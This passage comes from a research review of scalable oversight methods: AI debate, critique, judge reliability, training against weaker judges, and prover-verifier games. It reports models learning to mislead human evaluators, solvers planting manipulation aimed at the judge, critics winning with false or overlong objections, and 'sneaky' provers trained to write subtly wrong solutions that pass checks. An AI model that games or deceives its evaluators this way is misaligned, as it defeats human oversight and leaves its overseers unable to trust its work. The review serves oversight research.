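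A single critique also takes much less compute than a debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend it when the aim is only to label solutions, but they don't extend the advice to training, where later rounds of debate might have effects that their experiments could not detect.

### Checking the critic or believing it

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. The second condition fails when the judge only summarises what each side said.

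To measure checking, Elasky and colleagues counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself in transcripts where its verdict was correct. In the three May pairings where debate helped, judges did so 91–100% of the time when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked 67–82% of the time without a critic and only 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Those two judges were also about as good as their critics at classifying solutions, so the critics had little to add. The two conditions, frequent checking and a critic better than the judge at classifying solutions, held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiments cannot show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a well-supported hypothesis for their own set of models.

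Whether a judge benefited depended on whether the critic could check solutions better than the judge could. It was not enough for the debater to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since every debater in the May experiments had that advantage, including the two whose judges did not benefit.

Even judges that usually checked were heavily influenced by the critic. In the Qwen3.5-122B/35B pair, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, so the judge agreed with roughly half of the critic's mistakes. Part of that drop probably occurs because problems that fool the critic are also harder for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's superior ability. They think the judge is likely just "rubber stamping"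 the critic's opinion, even though they instructed it to verify solutions independently.

If the two recall figures are treated as plain accuracies, this judge would be more accurate than the critic only when the critic is right less than about 79% of the time. With a critic who is right 70% of the time, the judge would be right about 75% of the time. With a critic who is right 90% of the time, the judge would be right about 83% of the time, so an overseer would do better to follow the critic directly. The judge is then useful mainly as protection against a weak or dishonest critic, and these experiments did not include dishonest critics.

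### Two objections from Julian Michael

Michael, whose 2023 study introduced the consultancy baseline, raised two objections in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The first concerned the format, in which the critic, unlike an opponent in standard debate, could agree with the proposer and had nothing to gain from misleading anyone. Michael wrote that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading model with some extra steps around it.

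Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is not adversarial. They chose it to make a fair comparison with open consultancy, where the consultant isn't forced to lie either. They plan to train models in both adversarial and cooperative versions. Until then, their results show the value of a second opinion from a stronger model that gives its best answer. Such an opinion is useful for grading, but an overseer who suspects the stronger model of deception could not rely on it.

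Michael's second objection was that the F1 score might favour debate. Suppose half of all solutions are right and two judges guess at random. The judge who accepts half of the solutions gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the one who accepts 90% gets about 0.40 because those guesses are less balanced. Judges agree with the proposer more often in consultancy, so debate could score higher without improving their judgment.

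In reply, Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Both guessers score 50% on this measure, so it removes the problem.

| Task | Debater / judge | Lead of debate over consultancy, balanced accuracy | Same lead, plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +14.0 points | +10.8 points |
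| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +13.1 | +10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +6.3 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +5.8 | +5.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +14.3 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.1 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) |

All five significant leads hold on both macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, so the objection generally fails. It partly holds for the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, where the lead was 0.155 in macro-F1 but only 6.3 points in balanced accuracy.

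### Asking the stronger models to settle the question themselves

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves further away from adversarial debate. Two strong models that disagree look for the "crux", the premise or reasoning step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then a weak judge reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

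The researchers took difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other specialised fields and kept those on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. They tested two pairs of models, each with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Average accuracy was as follows:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
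| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The new protocol scored 12.9 points higher than standard debate, but debate was a weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. Judges did better than in debate when the two models argued without responding to each other. On average, always taking the first answer of the stronger model in each pair would have beaten every protocol, though disagreement resolution beat this strategy for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. To use this strategy, an overseer would need to know which model was stronger.

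The judge had almost no effect on the outcome. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues present this as a strength, because a very weak judge does little harm. But the judge also caught few errors, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled on the wrong answer to about four in ten questions and the judge accepted nearly all of these answers. The protocol assumes that both models are sincerely looking for the truth, so two models that both wanted to deceive the judge could agree on a false answer.

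The researchers also varied the strength of the judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair. With the weakest judge on each set of questions, disagreement resolution did 6.3 points better than debate, but with the stronger judges it did about 3 points worse. This fits Elasky's experiments and Kenton's results for Gemma, where the weakest judges could not make use of an argument between stronger models.

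### Judges with the same blind spots

In all of Elasky's experiments, the judge and the critic came from the same family of models. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* pointed out that this could affect the results in either direction. Related models may understand each other's explanations better, which would make debate look more helpful than it otherwise would. They may also miss the same errors, so the critic fails to mention the flaws that the judge would overlook. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test judges from other families.

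A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Kenton and colleagues speculate that this is why their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as less persuasive than its general ability would suggest. Such a bias would be a broader form of models' known tendency to prefer their own writing.

Using models from different developers does not guarantee independent errors, as the overlap between Claude Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes in Shi and colleagues' study showed. Jiang and colleagues paired models from different companies, but they kept only questions on which one model began with the right answer, which excluded every case where both started out wrong. A shared blind spot would do the most damage in those cases, since neither model would have reason to object.

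People differ from AI models much more than two models differ from each other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives this as a reason for caution about its own results, because its judge and the model it supervised had similar designs and training data. Human overseers might catch some errors that a related model would miss, but they might also fall for arguments that would not fool a model. Experiments with model judges alone cannot show which would happen more often.

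## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's verdicts

Most of the experiments with human and model judges tested them on answers from models that hadn't been trained to be convincing. When a model is trained with the judge's verdicts as its reward, a kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts can go from rare to usual. The judge then makes many more mistakes, even though it hasn't changed. Researchers test for this by training a model on the judge's verdicts and checking its answers against the ground truth.

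### People rating a model trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the passages, they tried one reward model that imitated human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and another that imitated the preferences of people who compare chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. Too few human ratings of programs existed to do the same for code, so the researchers first watched how people checked programs. People mostly ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

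Freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, with access to the passage, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told them whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| | Passages, reward from Khan's data | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
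| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. With the reward from Khan's data, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the evaluator's first test, but afterwards wrong programs could pass every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

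Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true rewards. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flaws in the reward were probably to blame rather than the training method. The models trained on the flawed reward learned from stand-ins for human judgment, but they also misled evaluators who had no part in the training.

The result shows that ordinary training can raise evaluators' approval while barely raising quality, even when nobody designs the reward to encourage deception. The models had about seven billion parameters. The evaluators had little time and no AI assistance, so the result does not show how badly a well-supported team of experts would do.

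### Model judges that approve wrong answers

The same effect can be larger when a model does the judging. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a four-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length before answering, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to catch. After two rounds of training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Rewarding correct answers rather than approved ones raised accuracy by about three points without inflating the judge's approval.

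The gap between approval and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, the limit is 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured a gap of 73.5. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 83.6% accuracy, so the limit was about 16 points, and the measured gap was 8.6. The gap from judge hacking can be largest on problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are also the problems where an overseer most needs a reliable judge.

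Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou tested a panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three models agreed. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs. When Zhou used its verdicts as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth model, not used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. As with Wen's evaluators, the trained model's errors had become more convincing to judges in general.

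When Zhou told the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou merely told it to recompute the solution. If a judge works out its answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false approvals can't be higher than its own error rate.

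This judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, a protection that an overseer who can't do the task lacks. In a programming experiment, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 solutions and measured the gap between their approval of the chosen solutions and the share that worked. When judges wrote their own solutions first, the gap shrank for one with eight billion parameters but grew from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, which got most of its own solutions wrong.

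Judge hacking doesn't appear in every run. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with a Gemma model, approval rose without any improvement in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. A single run without judge hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### First attempts at training debaters

Debate is meant to help judges who can't solve the problem themselves. Training could make debate less helpful if debaters learn to manipulate the judge, or more helpful if they learn to find better evidence.

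*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first debate training that raised a judge's accuracy. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters played both debaters in debates about stories the judge couldn't see. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played out the debate from each version and trained the model towards the one that left the judge more confident in the side the model was arguing. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. It was more capable than the debaters, so its only disadvantage was not seeing the story.

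The judge became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, although no one rewarded them for making it accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve the judge's accuracy. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while consultants quoted fewer. Debaters who won more often with this judge also won more often with GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

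Rebuttals had little to do with debate's advantage:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A debate | 77% |
| Two consultants together, neither of whom saw the other's case | 75% |
| Two consultants separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| One consultant | 68% |

Most of the difference between one consultant and a debate disappeared once the judge could compare the two cases side by side. Single-turn debates, with no replies, produced equally accurate verdicts. An opponent may still matter during training, because a debater who offers no evidence looks worse beside one who does.

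Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so their experiment could show that the judge improved, but not whether training on debates makes a model more likely to give correct answers. Testing that requires letting the model choose its own answer.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment, used selection as an easier substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. Picking the solution the judge rates highest from a larger set imitates training the model harder to get high ratings from the judge.

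Without a critic, this selection raised the judge's approval on programming problems but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critique lowered approval and raised accuracy. Rebuttals helped further on programming problems and logic puzzles, but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs, where letting the model think longer before writing a solution worked better.

Picking the most damaging critiques gave no measurable improvement over using ordinary ones. A follow-up analysis in the comments found that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging over several made the judge's score more reliable. This is weak evidence against the idea that a critic needs to become a skilled opponent. The main experiment had 28 questions, and its estimates were too noisy to detect small gains. Selection also only picks from what an untrained model already writes. A manipulation that works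 on almost any question might emerge over hundreds of training steps but never appear among 50 samples.

Wells and colleagues (2026) did train their debaters, using reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. As *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* summarises their results, the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious objections. A solver can improve while its judge gets worse if right solutions are still rewarded more often than wrong ones. Suppose a critic's objections lead a judge to reject 70% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are right, only 43% of the verdicts are correct, but a right solution still has a 30% chance of reward, compared with 5% for a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment makes the same general point, that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

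This is a fragile basis for training, because if the critic improved until the judge rejected everything, right and wrong solutions would receive the same reward and the solver would have nothing to learn from. The solver in Wells's experiment could also do most of the problems already, so it had less to learn than it would have on harder tasks.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a larger experiment. It used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not train.

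A debate has two turns before the verdict:

1. The solver, called Alice, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, called Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both. Each player can reason privately, but the judge sees only the solution and the critique. In the single-player baseline there is no Bob, and the judge decides Alice's reward from her solution alone. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers to see how much it could improve with perfect rewards. In the other runs they used the true answers only for measurement.

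The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was overseeing a stronger one for most of the training.

In the baseline, Alice's accuracy rose and then fell, while her reward kept rising. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained manipulation aimed at the judge and unrelated to the mathematics. By 60%, almost all did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

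The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and around 0 if they carry no information. As with macro-F1, a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate. Alice's accuracy with debate also levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

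Performance that levels off may be more valuable than a high peak, because a developer without true answers can't see the peak and doesn't know when to stop training. With the baseline, training for too long makes the model worse while its reward keeps rising.

The critic seems to need training too, since untrained critics did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that ordinary critiques were enough. One likely reason for the difference is that picking the best of a few dozen samples puts far less pressure on the judge than a full training run, in which a solver has time to learn how to get past a fixed critic.

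Other ways of helping the judge failed. Hacking came faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it judged one at a time. Making Alice divide her solution into short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, to see whether training would correct her. Her accuracy started much lower, but she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak as before, with or without a critic. They call this a mild test. An instruction is easier to override than a goal a model has acquired through training, and they did not test a model with such a goal.

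### How much of the gap debate closed

These are the highest accuracies on problems that the models had not trained on:

| | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.70% |
| Single-player baseline | 72.63% |
| Debate | 74.74% |
| Training on true answers | 77.30% |

The researchers report that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. They use the single-player baseline as the floor:

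(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This measures how much debate adds to training on the judge's verdicts alone. It is not directly comparable with a PGR from weak-to-strong experiments, where the floor is normally the weak supervisor's own accuracy. Using the judge's 66.70% as the floor gives different figures, which are calculated here and do not appear in the paper:

| | Calculation | PGR |
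|---|---|---|
| Debate | 8.04 / 10.60 | 76% |
| Single-player baseline | 5.93 / 10.60 | 56% |

By this measure, a weak judge without a critic brought the stronger model more than halfway from the judge's level to the level it could reach with true answers. Debate added another 20 percentage points. Both calculations are legitimate, but someone who read "45%" as the share of the distance between the weak judge and the ceiling would underestimate debate and miss how well the baseline did.

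Both calculations also use the baseline's best point in training, which a developer without the true answers could not identify. Debate's advantage would be larger if both runs continued to the end.

The difference in peak accuracy is small in absolute terms. Debate reduced the share of wrong answers from 27.4% to 25.3%, eliminating about one error in 13. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is too confident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools four debate runs and three baseline runs, and the ceiling comes from a single run trained on true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the 45% would drop to 37% and the 76% to 69%.

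### Weaker judges and extra turns

To make the judge weaker, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its responses to under 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline then hacked the judge sooner. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a similar trend among judges from the same model family.

The weakened judge stayed most reliable when Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less reliable when the debate ended with the critique, and least reliable with no critic. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, training on the weakened judge's verdicts made Alice nearly as accurate as training on the normal judge's verdicts without the reply. Adding the reply did not help with the normal judge.

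This is some of the best evidence that more debate can make up for a weaker judge. Experiments without training had mostly found that extra rounds didn't help. But against the weakened judge, Bob often made false claims about what Alice had written, and Alice replied with accusations and emphatic formatting. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw her reply, perhaps because each side's claims gave it something specific to check.

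### Limiting what the critic can write

Debate worked in these experiments only with a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the judge favoured long critiques, so Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. All three limits kept training stable, although with 150 words Bob became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate.

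They conclude that with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Debate gives the model a second role from which to hack the judge, so it doesn't remove judge hacking by itself, and the designers have to keep either player from gaining too great an advantage. The critic starts with an advantage because it writes after seeing the solution, while Alice has to write a solution that will hold up against any criticism.

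Some errors take more than the allowed 150 words to explain, so the critic loses even though the solution is wrong. The researchers tuned the limit on problems with known answers, where they could see accuracy collapse. On a task without known answers, a developer would have to notice that the critic was winning too often and guess why.

The team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, says they tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, and they accept even lies from him if the pressure makes Alice's solutions more accurate. By late in training, Bob rarely conceded, whether or not he was told to confirm correct solutions, because his reward depended on persuading the judge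 that Alice was wrong.

This defence works only if Bob's false attacks hurt wrong solutions more than right ones. Alice and Bob share one set of weights, so it also relies on the model not carrying Bob's habits into other work. The experiments measured Alice's accuracy in mathematics and did not test her honesty elsewhere.

In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob when the judge reached the true verdict, whether he had to support Alice or oppose her. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when that was his only task. He learned to convince the judge of the truth much more slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy. Recognizing that a solution was wrong was not enough to convince a weaker judge, which may be one reason debate did not perform as well as training on true answers.

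The result is also limited by the choice of mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong and a critic can sometimes point to the line where the error occurred. A plausible argument on a question of judgment may have no such line. The researchers regard tasks without known answers as the most important open test. For these, they suggest training smaller models and using a more powerful model, which takes no part in the training, to stand in for the known answers.

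### Random errors and exploitable errors

Other research suggests that the judge's mistakes matter much less. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various judges to check replies against lists of criteria. Three leading models then graded the trained models. Those trained with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge tested. Gemma's grading cost about 99% less than grading by the three leading models. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing these results, so it may do less well elsewhere, but expensive judges did not guarantee better training.

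Plesner and colleagues also cite their earlier programming experiment, in which they deliberately made some rewards wrong at random. With up to 20% of the rewards wrong, the trained model finished within about one point of a model trained on clean rewards.

These findings are compatible with judge hacking, because a judge's error rate doesn't show whether a model can exploit the errors. For example, two hypothetical judges might grade a model that gets 60% of problems right, makes ordinary mistakes on 39%, and makes a special kind of mistake on the remaining 1%.

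| | Judge with random errors | Judge with an exploitable error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 80% of the time | Always |
| Accepts an ordinary wrong answer | 20% of the time | Never |
| Accepts the special kind of wrong answer | 20% of the time | Always |
| Accuracy before training | 80% | 99% |

The first judge makes 20 times as many errors as the second, but no strategy earns more reward than giving right answers. Its errors slow learning down and partly cancel out over many problems. With the second judge, a model that tries to solve the problem earns a reward about 60% of the time, while the special mistake earns one every time. A model that discovers this can end up making only that mistake, and the judge's accuracy then falls from 99% to zero.

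Learning to exploit a judge's errors can also generalize better than learning to solve problems. When the DeepMind researchers trained on a fifth of their problems, models trained on true answers lost more of their performance on new problems than models trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers think this is because each kind of problem needs its own mathematics, whereas a weakness in the judge may be similar across problems.

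Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test for exploitable errors, but some of their results suggest that the kind of error matters. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and the much smaller Qwen3 8B agreed with the leading models about equally well (both had an F1 score of about 0.76). Training Qwen3 8B on Gemma's verdicts gave one of the best results, but training it on verdicts from a copy of itself left it below its starting level. The researchers do not explain this collapse, which the judge's agreement score did not predict. It could be judge hacking or some other instability.

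A model also has to come across a judge's error before it can learn to exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge with a deliberate flaw, and a model began to exploit it after the judge had accepted about 300 flawed answers. Another model, which they had not primed to give such answers, gave only 5 in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. Training can therefore look safe because the model hasn't yet found the judge's weakness.

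## Prover-verifier training for checkable answers

Prover-verifier training teaches a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check, whereas a critic helps a judge by commenting on a finished solution. Researchers hope this training will also make the prover's solutions easier for people to check, even when those people could not have solved the problem themselves.

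### A game between a prover and a verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method as a game about yes-or-no questions. The prover sends the verifier one message about the question. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", so their interests conflict only when the true answer is no. A good verifier is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

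The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. A prover that goes first does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, since the verifier could use any information to spot the questions whose answer is no. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the question, the prover has to supply whatever evidence the verifier's rule requires. Anil and colleagues proved that this second version is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier's rule is complete and sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) later showed that this result can fail without the limits that the proof places on both players' strategies.

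In one of the 2021 experiments, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no blue plus, the prover sent the location that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. When the researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, the prover never succeeded. By contrast, a verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim in the same test. Its accuracy during training would not have revealed this weakness, because a verifier can also score well by relying on an accidental habit of its prover.

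### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the game to language models at OpenAI, using grade-school mathematics. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

One model from the GPT-4 family plays two provers. As the "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier. The verifier is a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training proceeds in rounds:

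1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, some come from the provers of earlier rounds, so the verifier learns from tricks that fooled its predecessors.
2. The prover also starts afresh and trains in both roles against this verifier, which no longer changes.
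3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

To calculate the reward, the researchers take the verifier's score for a solution and subtract the average score of the prover's attempts at that problem in the same role. This gives a relative score, V′. A correct solution suits the helpful role and a wrong one suits the sneaky role. The reward R is:

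- R = V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution suits the role
- R = −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution does not suit the role
- R = −1 if V′ is 0 or below

For four invented attempts at one problem, the rewards would be:

| Attempt | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
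| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses more for the correct solution in the third row than for the wrong one in the second, so the rule can reward convincing the verifier over being correct. The theory instead requires that any solution that fits the prover's role earn more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues tried such a rule, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

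### What changed over the rounds

The verifier became harder to fool over the course of training. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate attackers with three different reward rules. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three kinds of attacker after the first round, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them for several more rounds. The researchers point out that such tests cannot show that a verifier would withstand every possible sneaky prover.

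The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In the first round of training, it gave 5 × 9 as 36 in the problem about Shawna's father. Two rounds later, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is right, so a reader has to compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

To test whether people could check the solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution and collected 15,983 judgments. For comparison, they also trained a prover only to reach correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these highly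 optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been on solutions from the model before training. The method therefore kept solutions about as easy to check as they were at the start, but no easier, while the model got better at mathematics.

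People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. This result comes from an earlier ten-person pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. If the decline is real, the method has a limit, because the verifier is retrained on each new trick and the human checkers are not. A prover that learns to fool stronger verifiers may therefore also fool more people. The human results are reassuring only for a prover that is trying to be helpful. Hammond and Adam-Day also warn that such training deliberately teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could be turned against people.

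### The legibility tax

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". According to OpenAI, prover-verifier training achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Together these figures imply a starting accuracy of about 40%.

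Training for checkable answers may have reduced accuracy more than necessary, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model work in whatever way gives the best answers and training a second to write up the result.

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A "faithful" translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that should be easy to check and earns rewards only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the true answer, writes convincing arguments for a different one. A small verifier trains on the output of both. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

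| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But this follows from the design, since a translator that copies every answer will always be as accurate as its solver. The trade-off between accuracy and legibility is gone only if the translations are also easy to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. Training for legibility could now be producing right answers with poor explanations instead of wrong answers.

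One of their examples suggests that this can happen. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's solution gives 42 and 126 for the two days and then states the answer as 168. The sneaky translator's solution gives the same two numbers but states the answer as 126. Neither solution shows the addition, which is the step a checker most needs to see. Kim and Lee present the faithful version as an improvement because it is short and direct.

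The translator must also keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. A good translation would make those errors easy to spot. The tests measure whether the answers are right and whether they match the solver's, but not whether a reader or verifier would catch the wrong ones.

The 22.3% for ordinary training does not come from a close replication of the OpenAI experiment. Kim and Lee used much smaller models, changed several details of the training, and stopped it after four rounds. They also acknowledge that another major cause of the tax may be that the prover has no chance to reason before it writes its solution. If so, letting a model reason privately first could remove much of the tax without a separate translator.

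### Results on harder tasks

Hammond and Adam-Day tried several versions of the game on computer programs. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with help from GPT-4o as the prover. For each problem, the researchers used two solutions and put a subtle bug into one. Every version produced a more accurate verifier than training the verifier alone, and the best improvements were around 11%. Some of that advantage may reflect a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone became much more accurate when the researchers changed its training method.

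The same cycle of attack and repair can strengthen the programs that check AI agents' work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that weaker models could repair these programs so that stronger agents' attacks on them succeeded less often.

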